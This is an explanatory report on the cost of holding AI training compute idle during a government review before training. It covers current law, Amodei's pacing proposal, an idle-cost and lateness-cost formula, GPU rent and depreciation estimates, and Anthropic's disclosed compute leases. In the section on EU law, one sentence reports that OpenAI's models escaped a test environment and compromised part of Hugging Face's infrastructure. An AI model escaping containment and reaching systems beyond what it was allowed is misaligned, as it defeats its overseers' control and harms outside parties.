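# The cost of holding AI compute idle while a training run awaits government review

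## What would a review before training hold up, and what does waiting cost?

A review before training is a government assessment that must end in approval, or at least no objection, before a developer may start training an AI model. Proposals for such reviews concern frontier training runs, which train models at or near the limit of current capability on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. A developer that has assembled the chips and then has to wait gets less use out of them and brings its model to market later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the idea to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield argued that the extra burden is small because developers assess risks before a large run anyway, which is plausible for the paperwork but doesn't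 account for the delay.

### The stages of a run

Before a training run, the developer buys or leases chips, installs them in a data centre and links them into a cluster with a network fast enough for them all to work on one model at once. Meanwhile, its engineers prepare the data and test the training recipe on small models.

The next stage, pretraining, is usually the largest. The model processes a large body of text, code and other data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the data a little better. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or proving a theorem, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. After safety tests, the developer releases the model to customers. Belfield wrote that the most capable systems take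 months to train and tie up a large fraction of a company's computing power, and that only a few companies attempt such a run, once or twice a year. Reviews would therefore be rare, but each would hold up a very large amount of computing hardware.

A review before training would hold up the start of pretraining, and if the developer applies only when the cluster is ready, the whole cluster waits. By the time of a review before release, the chips have finished the run and gone on to other work, so a late decision postpones revenue but idles little compute. Belfield also separates the two, treating approval of runs as one line of regulation and a "release gate" as another. A statute would also have to settle whether approval of a run covers a long stage of reinforcement learning or whether that stage needs its own approval, which could stop the cluster a second time.

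### The law in December 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union makes a developer wait for government approval before starting a training run. Existing rules mostly require developers to publish or report information.

The EU's rules apply closest to the start of a training run. Article 51 of its AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers allocate compute well ahead, so the notice can fall due before training ends. But the Act imposes no waiting period, so training may continue while the Commission reviews the notice. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies even later. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of OpenAI, which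 informed the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

The United States had its own notice duty under President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and on 2 June 2026 he signed another that sets up a voluntary review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this reversal. According to EY, several developers had agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models. All of these measures concern models that are close to release.

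In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, the signatories agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. They also agree to set up an internal oversight team, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary, and companies don't need anyone's permission to begin training. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor.

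State laws don't restrict the start of a run either. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field, lists California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027), Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits (from 2028), and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

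A government can intervene even without an approval regime. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down two Anthropic models already on the market, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz covered the episode as it happened in *AI #173*. But the shutdown was an improvised halt to deployment, and no developer could have planned a training run around it.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two of the several bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so a training run could start unless the Secretary intervened. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, which makes it a moratorium rather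 than a review of individual applications. Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for federal AI charters would require approval before the release of high-risk systems rather than before training, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is already rewriting it to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

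### What Amodei proposed

The proposal closest to a review before training comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier".

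According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or put one to internal use. Government could then block commercial release or internal training if it found the risk unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that this power would be subject to a defined administrative process. Under the pacing principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety and security requirements. It could stop the training or deployment of models that passed the thresholds without meeting the requirements, even if the risk was not imminent. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed only that government be able to block deployment. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like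 a Cold War playbook* reported the comparison with aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry customers.

An agency's power to block a training run does not oblige the developer to wait for a decision. If a developer may file its risk assessment and start the same afternoon, the agency has to act quickly or interrupt a run in progress, and compute sits idle only if it does. The proposal becomes a review before training only if the law also holds the run until the agency has approved it or declined to object. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but a regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Belfield says governments fell back on compute as a proxy because capabilities often become known only after training. An agency deciding before pretraining would have to rely on forecasts, and one that waited for measurements would be stopping a cluster in the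 middle of a run.

The speed limit is separate from a review, though the two are easy to confuse because the limit is set in days. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, probably with exceptions for safety and security work. This period would start after training finished. The limit would slow research, but it would not shut down a cluster, and the company could keep training a successor with help from older models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has separately chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

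Whether Anthropic will push for any of this in Congress is disputed. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI pointed out that the one federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block models unless catastrophic harm was imminent.

### A stand-in for the length of the wait

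No government has run a review of this kind, so there is no record of how long one takes. There is a long record for a different review that must also finish before work starts, the one required by the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Since 1970, NEPA has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions, including granting permits to private builders, before they act. If the effects are significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement (EIS). If it is unsure whether they are, it can write a shorter environmental assessment (EA) to find out. Both have had legal deadlines since 2023. NEPA governs only the procedure, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may still approve the project.

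### Two timelines

The cost of a wait is the difference between how the same developer fares with and without it. The cluster is ready on day 0, the run takes T days, and the developer has the cluster until day H. Here w is the market rent for a day of the compute, and a is the daily value of whatever the compute does during the wait. V(0) is what the finished model is worth to the developer if it arrives on time, and V(d) is what it is worth if it arrives d days late. F is everything the developer owes or loses on the cluster up to day H through lease payments, interest and the fall in the chips' resale value.

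Without the wait, the developer trains for T days and has the remaining days for other work:

V(0) + (H − T) × w − F

With it, the compute does lesser work for d days, then trains for T days, and has d fewer days left at the end:

V(d) + d × a + (H − T − d) × w − F

Subtract the second line from the first, and write L(d) for V(0) − V(d):

C(d) = d × (w − a) + L(d)

The first term is the idle cost and the second is the lateness cost. F drops out because it is the same in both lines. It is a sunk cost, which the developer has already paid or owes regardless of what the reviewer does. The chips age and the rent comes due whether training starts in March or in April. The loss is an opportunity cost, the value of the best use the developer gives up, and it comes at the end of the timeline, when the developer has d fewer days for other work.

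The numbers in this example are invented. A developer leases a cluster for a year at $9 million a day, and the market rent then rises to $10 million a day. The training run takes 90 days and the review takes 30. During the review, the developer finds other work for the chips worth $6 million a day.

| The year's compute | No wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Other work during the wait | none | 30 days, $180 million |
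| Training | 90 days | 90 days |
| Other work after training | 275 days, $2,750 million | 245 days, $2,450 million |
| Total value of other work | $2,750 million | $2,630 million |
| Lease bill | $3,285 million | $3,285 million |

The idle cost is $120 million, which is 30 days × ($10 million − $6 million) per day. Using the lease payments for those 30 days instead would overstate it at $270 million. If the chips had done nothing, however, the idle cost would have been $300 million, more than the lease payments, because the developer leases the cluster for less than it is worth. Adding depreciation would be a mistake, because the rent already has to cover it.

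The estimate needs some small adjustments. Idle chips draw less electricity, and that saving belongs in *a*. If rents fall during the run, the days lost at the end are worth less than today's rent, so the formula somewhat overstates the idle cost. A bill does count when the wait changes it, for instance if the developer has to extend a lease to finish the run. But *w* already covers those extra days at the market price, so they shouldn't be added again.

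The two terms can be added only because w is a rent. If w included the model's profit, adding L(d) would count the same money twice. Suppose that the 90-day run produces a model worth $9 billion in profit. Spreading that profit over the run gives $100 million a day, or $3 billion for a 30-day wait. But the developer still trains the model and earns most of the profit later, and whatever part never arrives is L(d) by definition. With w as the rent, the terms do not overlap, because the idle cost covers other work that the chips could have done and the lateness cost covers this model's date of arrival.

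The cost of lateness is a function, L(d), rather than a daily rate, because it may differ from day to day. Ten days may matter very little if no rival is close to launching, and a great deal if one launches in the meantime.

### The developer's loss and society's

C(d) is the developer's loss. Society's can be larger or smaller.

When chips sit idle, the developer's loss is close to society's loss, because someone would have paid the rent to use them and nobody gets that use. But lease payments only move money from the developer to the owner of the data centre. If the developer sublets at a discount, the tenant gains part of what the developer loses.

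The gap between the developer's loss and society's is wider for lateness. When a customer leaves for a competitor because of the delay, the competitor gains the sale the developer loses, and society loses only to the extent that the competitor's product is worse or more expensive. Users who wait for the better model lose whatever it would have been worth to them above its price, and the developer's accounts leave out that loss. If the same review delayed every frontier developer equally, none would overtake another and each firm's L(d) would shrink, but users would wait just as long.

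The cost also depends on whether it is counted for the world or for the United States. Amodei reckons that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If a delay moves a sale from California to Beijing, the loss and gain cancel out in a global account, but an American legislator would count only the loss.

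C(d) also leaves out the harm that a review might prevent. A bill of several hundred million dollars would be cheap if the reviewer stopped a catastrophe and a waste if every run would have been safe anyway, but C(d) is the same in both cases.

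## What is a day of training compute worth?

The idle cost of a wait depends on w, the market value of a day of the compute. Developers don't publish that number, so outsiders usually estimate it from the depreciation in a company's accounts, the market rent for similar chips, or the payments in a lease. These estimates differ widely, and rent can be more than three times depreciation for the same chips. Market rent is the right measure of w, and the other two are mainly useful as checks on it.

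These estimates are for a standard cluster of 100,000 H100s. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most developers train on. Nvidia began selling it in 2022, and it is no longer the newest chip, but it has a long price history. A second set of figures covers 100,000 B300s, from Nvidia's current Blackwell generation. A B300 does much more work per hour than an H100, so the same run would need fewer of them.

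### Depreciation

Suppose each H100 costs $40,000 installed, including its share of the server, network and cooling. IntuitionLabs lists $25,000 to $40,000 for a new H100 alone, so the assumption may be a little low for the most expensive version. In China, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* records a seller asking 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, or nearly $60,000 a chip if the server holds the usual eight chips. But export controls push up Chinese prices, and SMM warns against inferring a market price from a single quote.

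At $40,000 a chip, the cluster costs $4 billion. Straight-line depreciation, which spreads an asset's price evenly over its expected life, comes to $1.8 million a day over six years, or $3.7 million a day over three.

B300s cost more, with an eight-chip server selling for $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to listings cited by the South China Morning Post and repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). That is $96,000 to $150,000 a chip, excluding the cost of networking the servers. Depreciation on 100,000 chips is $4.4 million to $6.8 million a day over six years, and twice that over three. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives a lower price of about $600,000 for what it calls a rack, probably the same eight-chip server. If so, six-year depreciation would be $3.4 million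 a day.

Depreciation is a poor measure of w because it spreads a past payment over a period that managers choose. In January 2025 Meta raised the estimated life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This cut the company's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley 2026). The servers did the same work under either schedule, and a month of idleness would have cost Meta the same amount.

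### Market rent

A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 market participants, put the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that rate, renting the cluster costs about $5.6 million a day.

Rents have risen since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions at specialist GPU cloud providers stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cluster is worth $6.6 million a day at the transaction price and $8.5 million at the advertised one. The transaction price is the better guide because the advertised median rests on only 36 listings, and SemiAnalysis notes that most rentals happen under privately negotiated contracts and that posted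 prices often lag.

Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to a Liquid Compute index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Liquid Compute is a start-up that tracks more than 200 data centre companies. At $7.19 an hour, 100,000 B300s rent for $17.3 million a day.

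| Daily figure for 100,000 chips | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation over six years | $1.8 million | $4.4–6.8 million |
| Depreciation over three years | $3.7 million | $8.8–13.7 million |
| Rent, one-year contract, March 2026 | $5.6 million | – |
| Rent, latest transaction price or index | $6.6 million | $17.3 million |
| Rent, advertised, October 2026 | $8.5 million | – |

The best current values of w are therefore about $6.6 million a day for the H100 cluster and $17.3 million for the B300 cluster, but neither is precise. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a B300 price of $10.85 an hour on 28 November from another index, which derives an "implied" price. At that price, w for the B300 cluster would be $26 million a day.

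Price indexes for the B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, differed even more early in the year. Silicon Data put the price at just under $5 an hour in January, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The investor Tunguz, using Ornn's index, put it at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later.

The indexes differ partly because they cover different transactions. S&P Global Energy, which is launching its own daily GPU price assessments, points out that prices vary with the chip generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract. Some firms that compile the indexes also have a stake in the market. Ornn arranges rentals, and Liquid Compute has applied to open an exchange for compute futures and options, as Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports.

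More fundamentally, nobody quotes a daily price for 100,000 chips on a single network. SemiAnalysis found that even 64 older chips were hard to find in early 2026, and it says that very large clusters go to AI developers on four- or five-year deals. A developer that suddenly offered 100,000 chips for a month might have to accept less than the index price, because few tenants could use them all at once. In a severe shortage, it might get more. The index is a fair middle estimate, but a range of a third above or below it would be reasonable.

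### Do chips last three years or six?

The gap between the two depreciation figures reflects a public dispute about how long AI chips last. Most large technology companies write them down over five or six years (Mint, *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*). CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, uses six (Bizety, *GPU Depreciation*). The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026) sets out both positions in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* and argues that old chips still in working order do not prove that the accounting is right.

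The hardware itself lasts well beyond three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud kept Nvidia's P100 in service until nine years after its launch, and that Microsoft's Azure kept the V100 for eight. Zeoli also calculates that a research cluster in Illinois had to replace 0.36% of its A100 cards (the H100's predecessor) and 0.82% of its H100 cards per year. The H100 rate is based on only about two replacements among 608 cards over 146 days. Still, these rates suggest that chips rarely wear out before their owners want to retire them.

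A working chip can still lose most of its value when a better one appears. Rents are the best public evidence of this economic depreciation, the fall in what a chip could earn or sell for. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page lists the middle half of H100 rents on one-year contracts as $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or by about a fifth each year. Many people in the industry expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

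Instead, the price rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI coding tools and other systems that run many steps on their own, and from image and video generation. More expensive memory chips also raised the price of new servers and led some operators to postpone purchases. In April the midpoint was $2.40, or 79% of its level three years earlier. A chip with a three-year economic life should have been earning almost nothing by then.

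The rise spread to other chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that every chip model it tracked rented for more than a six-year straight-line decline would predict. The size of the increase is less certain. Newsable reports that H100 rents have risen 35% since January, while a Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the rise at 54%, after a fall of about 23% in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis' contract prices were rising during that fall. Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund has also invested in Ornn, according to Newcomer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that an H100 was worth more than a year before, but Meta reports higher profits the longer its chips last.

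These rents are strong evidence against a three-year life for the H100, but they don't establish a six-year life for newer chips. Rajgopal points out that rent is a flow of income rather than a price, and that a buyer pays for future rents. A three-year-old chip that earns 79% of its original rent is worth less than 79% of its original price, because it has fewer years left than a new one.

The prices of new chips are another reason for caution. At $7.19 an hour, a B300 brings in about $63,000 a year, or 42% to 65% of its cost including its share of a server. An asset that held its value wouldn't need to earn so much. Owners may expect its value to fall steeply, or the shortage may be giving them unusually large profits, and today's prices fit either explanation. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most in its early years, and the H100's rental history partly supports this. At SemiAnalysis' midpoint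 prices, an H100 rented continuously from 2023 to 2025 earned about 42% of its three-year income in the first year.

Chips lose value whether they are idle or working, so a review doesn't cause that loss. In the winter of 2025–26, rents were rising and the H100 wasn't even losing earning power. But higher rents make each idle day more expensive. Leaving the standard cluster idle would have cost $4.1 million a day at October 2025 rents and $6.6 million a day a year later.

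The idle days come after training, by which time rents may have changed. If rents fall by a fifth a year, they will be 5% or 6% lower after a 90-day run. If they rise as fast as they did last winter, they will be about 20% higher. Futures prices would show what traders expect, but the exchange operator CME has postponed its planned GPU contracts, which still need regulatory approval. Rents can also change quickly, as B300 rents did when they fell in November. The Business Times links that fall to new US limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, which left Asian data centres with spare capacity that they tried to rent to American customers.

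### What the rent already includes

Rent already covers depreciation, along with interest, electricity, the building, staff and any profit. The table breaks the H100 cluster's rent into these parts, assuming 10% annual interest on the $4 billion.

| Part of the daily rent | If chips last six years | If chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Interest | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
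| Electricity | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Building, staff, unrented hours and profit | $3.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Total rent | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |

The rent is the same in both columns. If the chips have a shorter life, more of the rent goes toward replacing them and less is left for everything else. Adding three-year depreciation to the rent counts the chips twice and gives $10.2 million a day, which is 55% too high.

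The electricity figure is based on Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceX's AI subsidiary leases to Anthropic. It has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, so the standard cluster would draw about 136 megawatts. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, shutting the cluster down completely would save about $230,000 a day, or 3.5% of the rent.

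A B300 cluster draws more power, but its rent is also higher. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of the closely related GB300 chips, so 100,000 of them would use about $350,000 of electricity a day, or 2% of the rent. Leaving them idle would save less than that, because a developer that expects approval any day will keep the machines on, and they draw some power even when idle. If the rent includes electricity, the saving may go to the cluster's owner rather than the developer.

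Idling also reduces wear on the chips, but this saves even less. If the H100 replacement rate of 0.82% a year is right, the cluster loses about 820 chips a year to faults, which works out to $90,000 a day, and some of those chips would fail while idle too. Neither saving changes the estimate much.

### What Anthropic's leases cost

Most developers keep the terms of their compute leases private, but Anthropic disclosed terms of its own on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes each contract. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that an amendment of 10 November raised two of the amounts.

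| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year equipment leases; no exit except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Minimum owed regardless of use; exit only if Google commits a material breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Minimum owed regardless of use; exit only if Amazon commits a material breach |
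| Microsoft | $47.2–49.2 billion | Minimum owed regardless of use; exit only for a material breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Charges start on delivery; exit only in limited cases |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Either side may end $34.9 billion of it |

The largest monthly bill is from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary formerly known as xAI. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $102 million a day, once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That covers everything Anthropic leases from SpaceXAI, including chips that serve customers, so a review of one training run would leave only some of that capacity idle. At the B300 index price, $102 million a day would rent about 590,000 chips, nearly six clusters of the size used here.

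Anthropic's bill for all its uses of compute is larger still. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or $194 million a day.

A price per chip is hard to calculate from these totals because Anthropic doesn't break its capacity down by chip type, but the May version of the SpaceX deal allows a rough upper limit. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave the price as $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, so it was renting at least 220,000 chips and paying at most $7.80 an hour for each. This limit is consistent with market rents but too loose to give a more precise estimate than they do.

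Many of these contracts are take-or-pay leases, under which the tenant owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in cloud commitments, much of it owed regardless of use. At $102 million a day, Anthropic would owe $3.1 billion over 30 days even if the reviewer approved the run immediately, so that sum is a sunk cost and should not be counted as the cost of a month's review.

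Fixed payments can still matter because the developer has to keep making them while a review delays a model and the income it would bring. Anthropic could manage a short wait. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. That was about twice what it must pay over the next year. A smaller developer with one large lease and no product on sale might not survive a wait, even if the opportunity cost looked modest.

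The amended filing also shows why an old contract price can understate w. In the third quarter Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about $54 million a day. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. It was one of the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports as $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. If a held-up run ties up chips that Anthropic had planned to use for customers, the company may have to replace them at the short-term price, whatever it pays for the originals.

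The market rent is harder to establish for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which account for some of Anthropic's largest commitments, including the Broadcom leases. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. A TPU cluster may be worth as much as a GPU cluster to Anthropic but considerably less to anyone else. If so, using an Nvidia rent for w would overstate what the market would pay for the idle chips.

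### How an exit right limits the loss

The SpaceXAI agreements are the main exception to the take-or-pay pattern. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April and the second by the end of May. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) assumes notice at the end of those months and gives late April and late June instead.

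A contract's headline value is much less informative when a party can exit early. When the deal became public in May, reports valued it at about $45 billion over three years. According to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, Elon Musk then described it as a 180-day lease that either side could end afterward with 90 days' notice. If notice could be given only after the 180 days, Anthropic had committed to about nine months, or at most $11 billion.

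A developer that can end its lease on 90 days' notice can limit its idle cost to 90 days' rent. Suppose it leases the H100 cluster for a year at the market rent of $6.6 million a day, and the chips sit idle during a 180-day review. Without the right to leave, the idle cost is $1.18 billion. With it, the developer can give notice on the first day, stop paying after 90 days, and rent another cluster when approval comes. That reduces the idle cost to $592 million, though the developer also has the trouble of moving. In a 30-day review the right saves nothing, because the review would end before the notice period did.

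The cap is higher when the lease is below the market price. If the developer had signed at March's price of $5.6 million a day, leaving after 90 days would also mean losing a discount of nearly $1 million a day for the remaining 275 days. That loss of about $257 million would bring the cost of leaving to $849 million, which is still less than the cost of waiting, but by a smaller margin. In a shortage, the developer may not find a replacement cluster of the right size at any price, in which case leaving means giving up the run.

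The developer also has to decide whether to give notice before it knows how long the review will take. If it waits 60 days, it pays for 150 idle days instead of 90, and the cost in the simple example rises to $986 million. If it gives notice at once and approval arrives on day 40, it has to ask the landlord to let it stay, possibly at a higher rent, or finish the run somewhere else. A review with a firm end date would let the developer decide on the first day whether to give notice.

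SpaceXAI has the same right to end its contract, and rising rents would give it a reason to do so. A developer could win approval for a run after the cluster's owner had rented it to someone else. Neither company had reported giving notice by mid-November. Anthropic and Lambda both gained the right to cancel $34.9 billion of their contract after Lambda missed a deadline for securing a building, but Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to. Most of Anthropic's other large contracts have no such cancellation right, so if a review held up a run on the chips they cover, Anthropic would have to find another use for those chips.

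## How much of the compute would stand idle?

A review before training holds up one job, and the chips can do others while the developer waits. The more valuable that other work is, the closer a is to w and the smaller the idle cost. Sometimes the idle cost is zero. Suppose a developer has a cluster for a year and plans to train a model for 90 days, then use the chips to serve customers. If a review takes 42 days, the developer can serve customers during the review, train the model, and then go back to serving customers. By the end of the year the chips have done 90 days of training and 275 days of customer work, the same as without the review. The review still delays the model, which is a separate cost.

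The same example shows why a should rarely exceed w. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers, according to figures Tom's Hardware took from the company's S-1. A developer that could earn $7 from each dollar's worth of held compute would not necessarily profit from waiting. Customers would presumably pay about as much after the run as during the wait, so the days the developer loses at the end would be worth more too. The $7 is also an average that reflects the models Anthropic has already trained, its staff and its sales partners, which an extra chip does not provide.

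### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customer demand has consistently exceeded supply. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

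The $5.93 billion of compute over 181 days comes to about $33 million a day, which is the most a hold could waste daily. If all of that compute stood idle for 42 days, the length of the delay Anthropic has since imposed on itself, the company would lose about $1.4 billion worth. Counting free access as research would raise the figure to $1.5 billion.

A review of one run would idle much less than $33 million of compute a day, because the $5.93 billion also includes experiments, work on other models and whatever Claude does for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. The standard cluster of 100,000 H100s, at $6.6 million a day, would account for about a fifth of the $33 million, and the B300 cluster about half.

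The ceiling has risen since June. Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. If research took the same share as before, stopping all of it for 42 days would idle about $3 billion of compute. The share was probably smaller, though, because, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic made that quarter's short-term purchases to keep up with customer demand. Both ceilings value compute at what Anthropic paid, which may be less than the market rent.

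Some chips would be idle even without a review, so C(d) should include only the idleness that a review adds. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format in which developers would publish how they use their compute. Its example counts 7% of compute as idle, which covers standby machines, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. Another 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, and about a fifth to serving customers. These percentages are illustrative, although the research share is close to the Tom's Hardware estimate for Anthropic.

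### Where the held chips could go

For a developer that is short of capacity, the most promising use of idle chips is serving paying customers. An H100 cluster held idle could have replaced about an eighth of the costly short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter, and a B300 cluster about a third. The developer saves money only if it knows the chips will be free before it commits to buying other compute.

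OpenAI appears to have had a similar shortage. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI told investors in a spring memo that computing power had become the limit on its product. OpenAI had a motive to stress the shortage, because it was using the memo to argue that it could expand faster than Anthropic. But Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases are hard to explain without a shortage.

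Extra capacity doesn't always bring in more revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text or code, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly fee. Serving more tokens to customers who pay by the token raises revenue immediately. Subscribers might get faster answers or looser usage limits, but the developer gains only if that persuades people to join, stay or upgrade.

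A developer could also use the chips for smaller experiments, or let its own staff use existing models more heavily. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at the prices outside customers pay. If internal use can double in a month, it could fill a lot of chips quickly. Those prices probably overstate the value of this use, because researchers who don't pay for an agent will also use it for jobs worth less than the list price.

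At Anthropic's first-half rate of spending, moving a held H100 cluster to the company's other research would expand that research by about a quarter for six weeks, and moving a B300 cluster would more than double it. The most useful experiments presumably had chips already, and someone has to design the additional ones and study the results. If the additional experiments improve the delayed model, that gain should count either toward a or as a reduction in L(d), but not both.

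Post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, may be the easiest work to switch a training cluster to. The developer can put an existing model through more reinforcement learning and sell the improved version without pretraining a new one. Whether it may do so during a review depends on what the hold covers. If the law stops only one pretraining run, the developer can carry on with everything else. But Dean and Larsen define capabilities work to include experiments, data generation and the internal use of models for either purpose, as well as training. A hold on all of that would leave the cluster available mainly for serving customers and for safety research.

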